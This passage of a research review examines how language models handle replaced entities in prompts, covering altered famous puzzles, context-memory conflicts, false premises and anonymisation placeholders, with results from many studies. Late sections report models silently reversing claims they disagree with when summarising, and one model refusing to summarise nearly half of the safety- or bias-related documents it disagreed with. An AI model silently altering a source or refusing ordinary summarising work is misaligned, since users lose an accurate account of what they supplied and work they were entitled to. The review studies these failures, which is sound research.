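The model gets some answers right even with nothing blanked out because the new answers involve some randomness. Blanking out random words instead of the misleading keyword left the share of right answers at 38.0%, so the improvement depends on removing that keyword. The effect on a typical error is probably smaller, though, because the researchers chose questions in which two keywords pulled strongly in opposite directions. They also built a detector of wrong answers based on how preferences change after a keyword is removed.

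#### Varying how often a fact appears

These tests can't show that training frequency creates the associations. To test this, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on sentences about them. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. A weakly associated institution appeared in 2 of those sentences, and a strongly associated one appeared in 2 to 28, depending on the version of the experiment.

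The models then had to choose between the two people in a pair. The prompt stated that both were linked to the institution, so its mention gave no reason to prefer either. Even so, all three models favoured the person they had seen with the institution more often, and this preference grew with the difference in exposure. Between equal exposure and the largest difference, the preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen, from almost zero to 0.06 in Llama and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral. The direction was the same in all nine runs.

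This is good evidence that frequency can cause the pull, because the researchers changed the frequency and kept the test prompts the same. But the figures measure a shift in preference, not how many answers became wrong, and the effect in Llama was small. The experiment also altered only the last four blocks of layers in models that had already finished their main training.

### Altered versions of famous puzzles

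A famous puzzle is an extreme case of familiar wording, since nearly every copy online has the same answer. If someone changes a detail that affects the answer, a model may still give the answer to the famous version.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. The variants were written by hand, with constraints, numbers or other details changed so that each had a new answer. OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o got 29.5%, and five small open models got between 22.1% and 49.7%. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but gives no figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

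In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the famous version, the lions haven't eaten in three years, so they must be dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude all still chose the lions, explaining that three days without food would have killed or badly weakened them. The models made up this claim, which supports the familiar answer. The intended answer is the fire, which is meant to be safe because it is in a fireplace. That answer is open to dispute, but the claim about lions is false either way.

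*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 riddles and on altered versions in which the trick no longer applied. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models answered every item ten times and averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles but 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered versions were not especially hard to understand. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered versions, the model had looked for a trick.

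To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

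The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered versions right. A strong association therefore doesn't necessarily determine the answer, as with the keywords in ScientistQA.

Neither set of puzzles gives an error rate for entity replacement. In four of the riddle study's 30 listed pairs, almost the only change is to one day or number, as in the cowboy riddle. Another five pairs change a number along with other wording. The remaining 21 change a condition or some other part of the text, such as "can't open locks" to "can open locks". No pair replaces a named person or place. Fascendini and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the different changes, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't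 say how many of their variants changed only a number.

The riddle study also ran all its models without extended thinking, which may have worsened their results. In ScientistQA, more thinking cut the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 23.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. Thinking doesn't fully solve the problem, since o3 reasons before it answers and still got about 40% of the *Phantom Recall* variants wrong.

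### When the pull changes the question

Familiar wording can also lead the model to answer a different question. In a well-known puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In one *Phantom Recall* variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One reply explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which restores the original question. A person might also mistake the odd phrase for a slip, so a badly worded replacement can prompt this kind of correction.

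Hu and colleagues describe a similar error. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is sensible for most 50-metre trips but would leave the car at home. The short distance seems to have led the models to answer a more common question about how to travel. On 500 choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These replies still mention the car wash and the distance, so a checker that only compares the subject of the reply with that of the question could easily miss the error.

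A name with meanings in several fields could take the answer further off topic. Suppose someone replaces "Sumatra" with "Java" in the question "What are the main exports of Sumatra?" The question still makes sense because Java is another Indonesian island. But Java is also a programming language in which "main" and "exports" have technical meanings, so a model could give an off-topic explanation of code rather than revert to an answer about Sumatra. None of the experiments above tested ambiguous names, so how often this happens is unknown. If the latent-key account is right, the risk should be greatest when the unintended meaning is much more common in the training data and few other words in the prompt point to the intended one.

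## What happens when a replaced entity contradicts what the model remembers

Replacing an entity in a passage included in the prompt makes the passage contradict the model's parametric knowledge. Researchers call this a *context-memory conflict*. The model may follow the passage, revert to the answer it learned in training, mention both, or give an answer that neither source supports.

### The first measurements

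*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created such conflicts automatically. For questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, a program replaced every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage, usually with a random entity of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

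The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated:

*memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)*

For example, if a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the third group, which was often large. Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time but rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. For models trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, the share of original answers reached 75%.

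This conflict can also make a model invent an answer instead of reverting to the one it remembers. In a sample of 40 replies that matched neither the original answer nor the substituted one, almost half were invented. For example, one passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile". It actually means "the crazy chicken", but the model answered "the oiled bird".

These rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Longpre and colleagues used T5, an older model, and trained it on the question collections. It reverted most often on questions it had seen in training or on similar ones. Its training passages came from a search system and didn't always contain the answer, which made it more likely to rely on memory. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

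### Why later figures range so widely

Whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory depends largely on how the passage was written. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) compared passages in which only the entity had changed with passages that a model wrote from scratch to support the false answer. Models mostly gave the remembered answer when only the entity had changed, but readily switched to the false one when the whole passage supported it. Swapping a name can leave clues to the original in the surrounding text. For example, an encyclopedia entry altered to name Anthony Trollope as the author of *Jane Eyre* may still mention a childhood in Haworth and sisters called Emily and Anne.

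Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same tendency in 31 models. Their initial prompts gave a country the wrong capital in one sentence and then asked for its capital, with similar prompts on other subjects. Replacing that sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer. The wording of the question could matter even more. In Qwen3-14B, changing a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

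#### What the task asks for

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that earlier studies disagree because they mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees a document, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model has already given its own answer, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions tell the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested all three with false one-sentence documents, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table gives the share of replies that followed the document.

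| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last two cover 100. Once a model had answered, it was less likely to accept the false document if the subject was famous. Llama accepted it for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the most famous.

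The instruction had the largest effect. This is the best-supported part of the argument because the questions and documents stayed the same. The claim about document quality rests on earlier studies, since Jeripity Venkata didn't vary that quality. Most models accepted the replaced entities in his documents, which fits the idea that clues in the surrounding text cause resistance, because a single-sentence document has almost none. Some replacements were still impossible, such as naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a US senator, and Llama resisted some of these.

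Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied both the passage and the task. They kept questions with more than one defensible answer where a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then supplied a passage that supported the accepted answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For instance, if a model accepts that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one.

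There were five tasks:

1. Copy the sentence that answers the question.
2. Answer only from the passage.
3. Ignore the passage and answer from parametric knowledge.
4. Combine the passage with parametric knowledge.
5. Answer from two passages that disagree.

The third task was multiple-choice, and GPT-5.2 was supposed to ignore the passage. When the passage agreed with the answer the model had originally accepted, it chose that answer 89.2% of the time. This fell to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Because the task tested the model's ability to ignore a passage, these drops don't show a general loss of accuracy. The implausible contradiction was easier to ignore, but it was also harder to follow when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, and the model scored about 31 points lower than it did with an agreeing passage.

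When given two conflicting passages, the model was supposed to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. Adding a passage that supports the remembered answer therefore doesn't resolve the conflict, and the model still does worse when the replacement is plausible.

GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring a plausible passage, which seems to conflict with the 6% for GPT-5.5 in the table, but the two tests differed. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the questions were mostly about simple facts. Sun and colleagues used questions on which real sources disagree, so the contradicting passage was often as credible as the model's own answer.

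#### When the conflict hardly matters

On the copying task, contradictions had little effect on any model. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They asked nine open models to turn short lists of facts into sentences, after replacing entities in some lists with random ones of the same type. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, sentences written from the altered lists scored only 0.05 lower than those written from the true lists. Telling the models to treat the lists as authoritative made almost no difference.

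One reason may be that the facts concerned Czech and Slovak subjects that the models often hadn't learned about. Even the best model correctly classified lists as true, altered or fictional only 54% of the time. When a model had learned a fact, it could still use that instead of the altered version in the list. Given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

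The choice of judge also affected the result. The difference was 0.05 with Kimi K3, whose ratings agreed fairly well with human ones, and 0.18 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose ratings agreed less well. Judges can also have context-memory conflicts. In one case from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o marked a reply wrong for repeating a passage's advice to use motor oil for toothache, although the reply was supposed to follow the passage.

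Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject supplied text. Direct conflicts with what a model remembers are rare in the documents that search systems retrieve. They are much more likely when someone replaces entities on purpose, so the artificial tests are more relevant to that case.

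### When the model corrects the text

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a summary that is true but unfaithful to its source. A teacher asks a model to summarize a student's essay, which describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model instead calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The teacher would wrongly conclude that the student knew who Confucius was.

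The example contains two replacements, "US" for "Chinese" and "Civil War" for "Spring and Autumn". Li and colleagues put the result for each replaced entity into one of four classes, depending on which name appears in the reply. For the first replacement, the classes would look like this:

- *Faithfulness adherence:* only the replaced entity appears, as in "a US philosopher".
- *Harmful factuality:* only the original appears, as in "a Chinese philosopher".
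- *Dual presence:* both appear, as in "a Chinese philosopher, not a US one".
- *Entity omission:* neither appears, as in "an influential philosopher".

The researchers altered 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. For *soft* replacement, they used BERT, an older language model that represents an entity as a list of numbers, *v*. They added random noise to the list:

*new list = v + α × noise*

They then chose the word in BERT's vocabulary whose list was closest to the new one. At the usual noise strength of α = 0.1, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". For *hard* replacement, they asked GPT-4o for a different entity of the same type with similar length and capitalisation.

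Eight models then summarised and rephrased the texts and answered questions about them. The table shows the share of replaced entities for which only the original entity appeared in the summaries and rephrased texts.

| Model | Summary, soft | Summary, hard | Rephrasing, soft | Rephrasing, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
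| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3B | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 1B | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The rates look low partly because the summaries left out at least two thirds of the replaced entities. When these omissions are excluded, GPT-4.1's summaries restored the original entity 33% of the time after soft replacement and 12% after hard replacement. Llama 1B's summaries did so 6% and 5% of the time, respectively.

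Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models tended to keep remembered answers, though the trend was stronger in some model families than in others. But o4-mini had the highest rates for summaries, so size can't be the only explanation. Rates may be higher after soft replacement because it can turn a name of several words into a single word, which made some of the results look like damaged text that needed repair.

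#### Position in the text

When summarizing, GPT-4o corrected entities from the start of a text far more often than later ones. The next table shows its results after soft replacement, first as a share of all replaced entities and then with omissions excluded.

| Entities replaced | Summary, all | Summary, without omissions | Rephrasing, all | Rephrasing, without omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
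| In the first quarter | 11.8% | 41% | 18.0% | 22% |
| In the middle half | 2.4% | 31% | 16.6% | 24% |
| In the last quarter | 1.0% | 21% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Central to the topic | 20.5% | 43% | 17.6% | 22% |

Much of the apparent effect of position comes from what a summary includes. Without the omissions, the rate for the first quarter is about twice the rate for the last quarter, instead of twelve times as high. In rephrasing, which keeps more of the text, position makes almost no difference.

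The model may have copied some of the corrections from the text rather than recalled them from memory. When Li and colleagues excluded entities that appeared more than once, GPT-4o's rate for the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7% in summaries after hard replacement. Their description of this check suggests they may have replaced only the first mention. If so, later mentions still contained the original name.

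#### Answering questions

Models have less room to leave things out when they answer questions. In one test, they read the altered text and then had to choose between the original entity and its replacement. The test included only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original text. GPT-4.1 chose the replacement 64% of the time after hard replacement and 40% after soft replacement. Llama 3B chose it 83% and 66% of the time. But the original was always the first option, so a model that tended to choose the first option would appear to be correcting the text.

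On open questions, where the models had to supply the name themselves, GPT-4.1 matched the altered text 75% of the time after hard replacement and 46% after soft replacement. Llama 1B matched it 63% and 38% of the time, although it rarely restored the original name in summaries. A low score on open questions doesn't measure how often a model restored the original, because the model may also have misread the text or given a name that was neither the original nor the replacement.

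#### Three mechanisms

Li and colleagues looked for explanations in the replies that contained both names, and found three patterns:

- *Error correction* contrasts the two. Given a text that called Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, a model replied that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest.
- *Coreference and homonym mixing* confuses names and the things they refer to. A model might treat IBM and International Business Machines as two companies, or confuse George Washington with the city.
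- *Conflation* merges separate entities into a made-up event. In one example, a text mentions a film with Leonardo DiCaprio and an award for Brad Pitt, and the reply puts both actors in the film.

GPT-4.1 rated the strength of each pattern from 0 to 5. In its own summaries after hard replacement, error correction scored 2.45, conflation 1.59 and mixing 0.14. In GPT-4o-mini's summaries, conflation scored slightly higher than error correction. These patterns describe how the replies look, not what happens inside the models. They also come only from replies that contain both names, so they may not explain why a model silently restores the original name.

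#### An instruction that helps

The researchers then told the models to use only the given text and not their "interior knowledge". After soft replacement, this instruction roughly halved the harmful-factuality rate in summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's rate fell from nearly 6% to less than 2.5%. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't remove the problem. It had no effect in the Czech and Slovak study, possibly because there was little to correct.

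### Whether correcting the text is a fault

A model shouldn't correct the text when the user wants to know what it says. A teacher needs to see a student's mistakes, for example, and a doctor needs a patient's own account of the symptoms. But if someone pastes in the essay on Confucius and asks when he really lived, the model should give the correct dates rather than repeat the essay's claim that he lived during the Civil War.

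*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) argues that routine task requests suppress corrections that models have the knowledge to make. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises models for making changes without saying so. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe, and had 22 model versions summarise them. All 22 were less faithful to the claims they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. These documents change whole claims and not just names, so the figures aren't rates for entity replacement.

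Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports the claim unchanged and adds a separate disclaimer. They also distinguish failures that a reader can see, such as a refusal, from those a reader can't, such as a silently reversed claim. On claims related to safety or social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3 70B silently reversed the claim in 46.9%.

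A good summary of the essay might be: "The student describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. In fact, he was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period." This reports the mistake and openly corrects it. Under the four-class scheme it would count as dual presence, the same class as a reply that muddles the two versions, so someone would need to read the replies in this class before calling them errors.

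## How to make a replacement that leaves the question answerable

Nobody can fairly blame a model for a wrong answer if the replaced prompt has no right one. Take this short biography:

> Marie Curie was born in what is now Poland in 1867. In 1903, at 36, the Polish physicist became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. She won a second in 1911, eight years later.

The question is how old Curie turned in the year of her second prize, and the answer is 1911 − 1867 = 44.

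Suppose someone changes only the birth year, to 1907. The text now puts Curie's first prize four years before her birth, but still gives her age at the time as 36. A model might answer 4, because 1911 − 1907 = 4. It might answer 44, either from memory or by adding the eight years between 1903 and 1911 to 36. Or it might object that the dates are impossible. All three replies are defensible, so none of them tells us much about how well the model reads.

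### Five steps

1. List every mention of the entity, including those in the question and the expected answer. Curie appears by name, as "she" and as "the Polish physicist". "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize" also fits nobody else, so it would identify her even under a new name. Tighidet and colleagues broaden such descriptions where they can, so that the model doesn't have to reconcile an invented name with a famous person's record.
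2. Choose the kind of replacement. An invented person works here because the prompt, unlike a bare question, contains the answer.
3. Replace linked details together. A new country needs a new nationality, and a new birth year needs a new age.
4. Check that the new details fit each other and the wording around them.
5. Work out the new correct answer from the new text, before any model sees it.

The result might be:

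> Orlena Vashtrick was born in what is now Dremmol in 1874. In 1909, at 35, the Dremmolese physicist became one of the first women to win a Talvern Prize. She won a second in 1915, six years later.

The answer is now 1915 − 1874 = 41. A birth year of 1871, with the age changed to 38, would have been just as consistent, but the answer would still have been 44, so a model that somehow recognised Curie and recalled her age would have looked correct. The new answer has to differ from the old one if the purpose is to catch reverted answers.

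### Rules for longer documents

A biography of three sentences is easy to check by eye, but an encyclopedia entry can contain dozens of entities. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues wrote down the constraints for each document as explicit rules. These are the main kinds:

| Constraint | Example in the original | What the replacement must do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching attributes | Syria and "Syrian" | Take the country and the nationality from the same invented place |
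| Order | A company's founding and its later merger | Keep the dates in the same order |
| Fixed gap | One event "a year after" another | Keep the two years exactly one apart |
| Sum | Fourteen casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died | Make the new parts add up to the new total |
| Plural | "10 selected players" | Use a number of at least 2 |
| Century | A 19th-century charter, adopted in 1875 | Keep the year inside the stated century |
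| Plausible range | A person who lived to 80 | Stay near the original value, so that nobody lives to 800 |

The rules connect entities to each other, not to their old values. For example, the casualties have to add up to the new total, not to the original fourteen. Equal numbers also need care because they may be unrelated, such as 12 players and 12 goals in the same document. A solver (a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of constraints) then picks new values that obey all the rules.

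Names need different checks. Tighidet and colleagues asked for invented names that English speakers can pronounce and that are not slight edits of real ones. A name must also suit its owner, so a relief charity can't have a name that sounds like an army unit. The researchers then searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names weren't already in use.

Jung and Gonen instead searched a fixed collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, trying four ways of capitalising each name, and threw out any name they found. Other people can repeat that search exactly, but it misses anything newer than the collection or spelled differently. A web search can find newer things, but its results change from week to week. Using both is safer, though a failed search is still good evidence rather than proof that the thing doesn't exist.

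An invented name can also be too vague. Two people rated Jung and Gonen's invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. If a name is really a description, a model can reasonably explain the words without claiming to know a particular thing, but a strict grader would still count the reply as a hallucination.

Preparing *MemoReason* this way took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs. A later audit still found 15 flawed questions, roughly 1.4% of the set.

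Automatic tools that skip this checking make more mistakes. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) studied tools that find identifying details in health records. Two of its authors examined 197 automatically generated substitutes and judged 65% well formed and 23% defective, but disagreed about the rest. The most common defects were values that had characters masked by x's, didn't fit the context, or were malformed or cut short. The two people agreed well with each other (0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less with labels from an AI model (0.47 and 0.49), so it is worth having a person read at least a sample of the replaced prompts.

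### When the replacement creates a false premise

The 1907 birth year is an obvious mistake because the contradiction is inside the text. A false premise is harder to notice when the sentence reads well and only outside knowledge reveals the error. In *DecoPrompt*, Xu and Ma (2024) wrote such sentences by pairing books with celebrities who hadn't written them. When they asked Llama 2 13B who wrote the novel *Time and Again*, it correctly named Jack Finney. But when they stated that the actress Monica Barbaro had written it and asked for more information, the model described a time-travel romance by Barbaro.

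That reply contains invented facts, but it doesn't mean that the model lacked the correct fact, because the model was going along with the user. Anyone who created this prompt by accident while testing knowledge of authors would wrongly record a failure of knowledge.

Models newer than Llama 2 also accept many false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests, with five wordings per claim, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, models failed to reject between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rejecting 73.7%, and GPT-5 Mini rejected 68.3%. For the most demanding wording, the failure rate rose to between 37% and 70%. So a model that objects to a false replacement in a neutral question may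 not object to it in a request to write something.

*Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 open questions about quantum computing and 350 questions built on a false premise, such as the idea that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7% on the open questions and 65.7% on the false-premise ones, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% and 64.9%. All nine models listed did worse on the questions they had to reject. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap isn't purely the effect of the false premise.

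How often a model objects also seems to depend on how its developer trained it. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports results for more than 80 models on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions with nonsensical premises. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than every other company's models, and Arena attributes this to training choices and not simply to model size or more reasoning. If so, two models with the same knowledge of an entity could respond very differently to the same careless replacement.

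A model that objects hasn't necessarily spotted the error, either. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods for catching false premises and found that the better ones also rejected more true premises. One of their test sets, Syn-QA², is close to our subject because its false premises come from swapping entities in facts from Wikidata. The researchers had models judge the assumption behind each question:

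| Model | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with web search | 94% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no sources | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, no sources | 96% | 23% |

Llama rejected 96% of the false assumptions, but it also rejected most of the true ones, so the 96% is little evidence that it can tell them apart. A test of false premises therefore also needs the original questions, whose premises are true.

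Wang and colleagues also looked at how common false premises are in practice. They labelled 100 questions that real people had put to chatbots and found one in about 13%. They then weighted their scores accordingly:

*overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises*

Both scores run from 1 to 5. A method that scored 5 on false premises and 3 on true ones would get 3.26 overall, while one that scored 2 and 5 would get 4.61. In the paper's tests, simply asking the question gave the best overall score. The 13% share of questions with false premises is a rough figure from a small sample, and the share may be higher in fields such as medicine. But a batch of careless replacements could easily contain far more false premises than that, and its failure rate would not describe ordinary use.

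The simplest safeguard is to sort the edited prompts before running them. Prompts with an intentional false premise form a separate test, and those with an accidental one need to be repaired or removed.

### What to put in place of the real name

People who test models can choose a replacement to suit the question. People who hide personal data start with a name they have to remove and can only choose what goes in its place. The common options differ in how much they preserve:

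| Substitute | "London" becomes | Shows what kind of thing it is | Keeps different entities apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic surrogate | Bristol | Yes | Yes |
| Numbered placeholder | LOC-1 | Yes | Yes |
| Category label | CITY | Yes | No |
| Random string | Xj92Lp | No | Yes |
| Redaction | REDACTED | No | No |

Replacing the user's city with another real one, such as Bristol, keeps the sentence natural, but Bristol has its own population, weather and history. If the answer depends on any of these, the model will answer for Bristol instead of the user's city. A numbered placeholder such as CITY_1 avoids this because it has no facts attached, but the model then can't answer questions about the city's population.

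#### Which names can change safely

*Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025) examines how often this matters. Three graduate students read 866 real ChatGPT prompts containing 1,195 named entities and judged whether replacing each entity would change the meaning or noticeably affect the reply. They considered 37% of the entities safe to replace, including 61% of people's names but only 8% of cities and countries (23 of 290). The students agreed with each other about 75% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between people and places is large.

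Serenari and Lee note that replacing Chicago with Los Angeles would ruin a question about Chicago's population. They allow this kind of swap for weather questions. Their tool may change Palo Alto to San Jose, ask for the weather there, and put "Palo Alto" back into the reply. The user then gets San Jose's weather under Palo Alto's name, which is accurate only if the two match. *SurrogateShield* takes a more cautious approach to requests such as finding a nearby restaurant, shifting the house number by 2 to 8 and leaving the area unchanged.

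#### Numbered placeholders on eleven benchmarks

In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues reported the broadest comparison so far of original and anonymised prompts. They gave five models 6,210 items from eleven benchmarks, replacing names, places, sums of money and other details with numbered placeholders. Before scoring, they restored the original entities in the replies. Scores fell most on RGB, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in retrieved documents. They improved most clearly on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

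| Model | RGB, original | RGB, placeholders | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Teuken 7B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

No model lost more than 10 points on any of the other nine benchmarks. Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose more points, because GPT-4o mini and Qwen had the largest average losses, at about 7 points each. But RGB accounts for more than half of every model's average loss, and without it the averages fall to about 3 points or less. Teuken's scores on two benchmarks also started near zero, so they could not fall much.

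The number of entities doesn't explain the collapse on RGB. MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, has nearly as many mentions per item (67, against 79 for RGB), and its scores hardly changed. RGB has four times as many *different* entities (35 against 9), but the researchers found no significant link between that number and the loss across all the benchmarks. The anonymising tool also missed up to about one entity in eleven. If it replaced a name in the question but not in a document, or the reverse, the model would have had trouble connecting the two.

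The researchers suggest that names in TruthfulQA questions trigger false associations, and that removing them prevents this. That is plausible and fits with models' tendency to follow familiar wording, but the researchers didn't test it, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse instead of better.

Their examples show that some of the losses have little to do with how models handle unfamiliar names. One question asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and the tool replaced "Europe" with a placeholder. Another said that the euro had moved from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what had happened to it. The tool hid both amounts, and the model guessed that the euro had fallen. These questions had become unanswerable, so the best reply would have been to say so, but the scoring couldn't reward that.

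Some score gains aren't meaningful either. In one medical question, the tool hid three of the four answer options and replaced "his wife" with "Azalea Kahler", which removed the information that she was his wife. The model picked the only readable option and got full marks, although the listed correct answer was hidden.

The researchers also compared substitutes on three of the benchmarks using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, the model scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with category labels and 0.52 with redaction. Random strings did about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse. It makes sense that keeping entities distinct helps, since a mystery with three suspects is hard to solve if they are all called PERSON. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program can turn "LOC-1" back into "London" but not "CITY" when there are several cities.

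Telling the model that a prompt has been anonymised can't restore missing information, such as an exchange rate. Adding a short or long notice before the prompt to warn GPT-4o mini that details were missing left its scores about the same.

All five models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models do. The unanswerable questions are a more lasting problem because no model can recover a missing number.

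#### Realistic surrogates

In *Say Something Else* (April 2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues had seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write messages for a user who wanted to keep something private. For example, an employee needs time off for a job interview and doesn't want the boss to know why. The model could leave the reason out (suppression), give a vaguer one (generalisation) or give a different, believable one (pseudonymisation). Another model played the recipient and asked two follow-up questions.

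A judge model then rated how well the messages achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient. Messages with pseudonyms kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected messages, compared with 86.6% for suppression and about 85% for generalisation.

The 98.5% doesn't show that realistic surrogates have solved the problem, because it measures something different from the losses on RGB. A message asking for time off works as well with a made-up dental appointment as with a real interview, because the reason doesn't have to be true. In the study that reported the 98.5%, nobody checked the accuracy of answers to a replaced question. Its usefulness ratings are also somewhat subjective, and the three judge models agreed only moderately. The study supports realistic surrogates where another detail could fill the same role, but not swapping Chicago for Los Angeles in a question about population.

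*SurrogateShield* has a similar limit because it uses BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Realistic surrogates scored 94.85% and category labels 81.59%, but two answers can score as very similar even if they differ in an important number.

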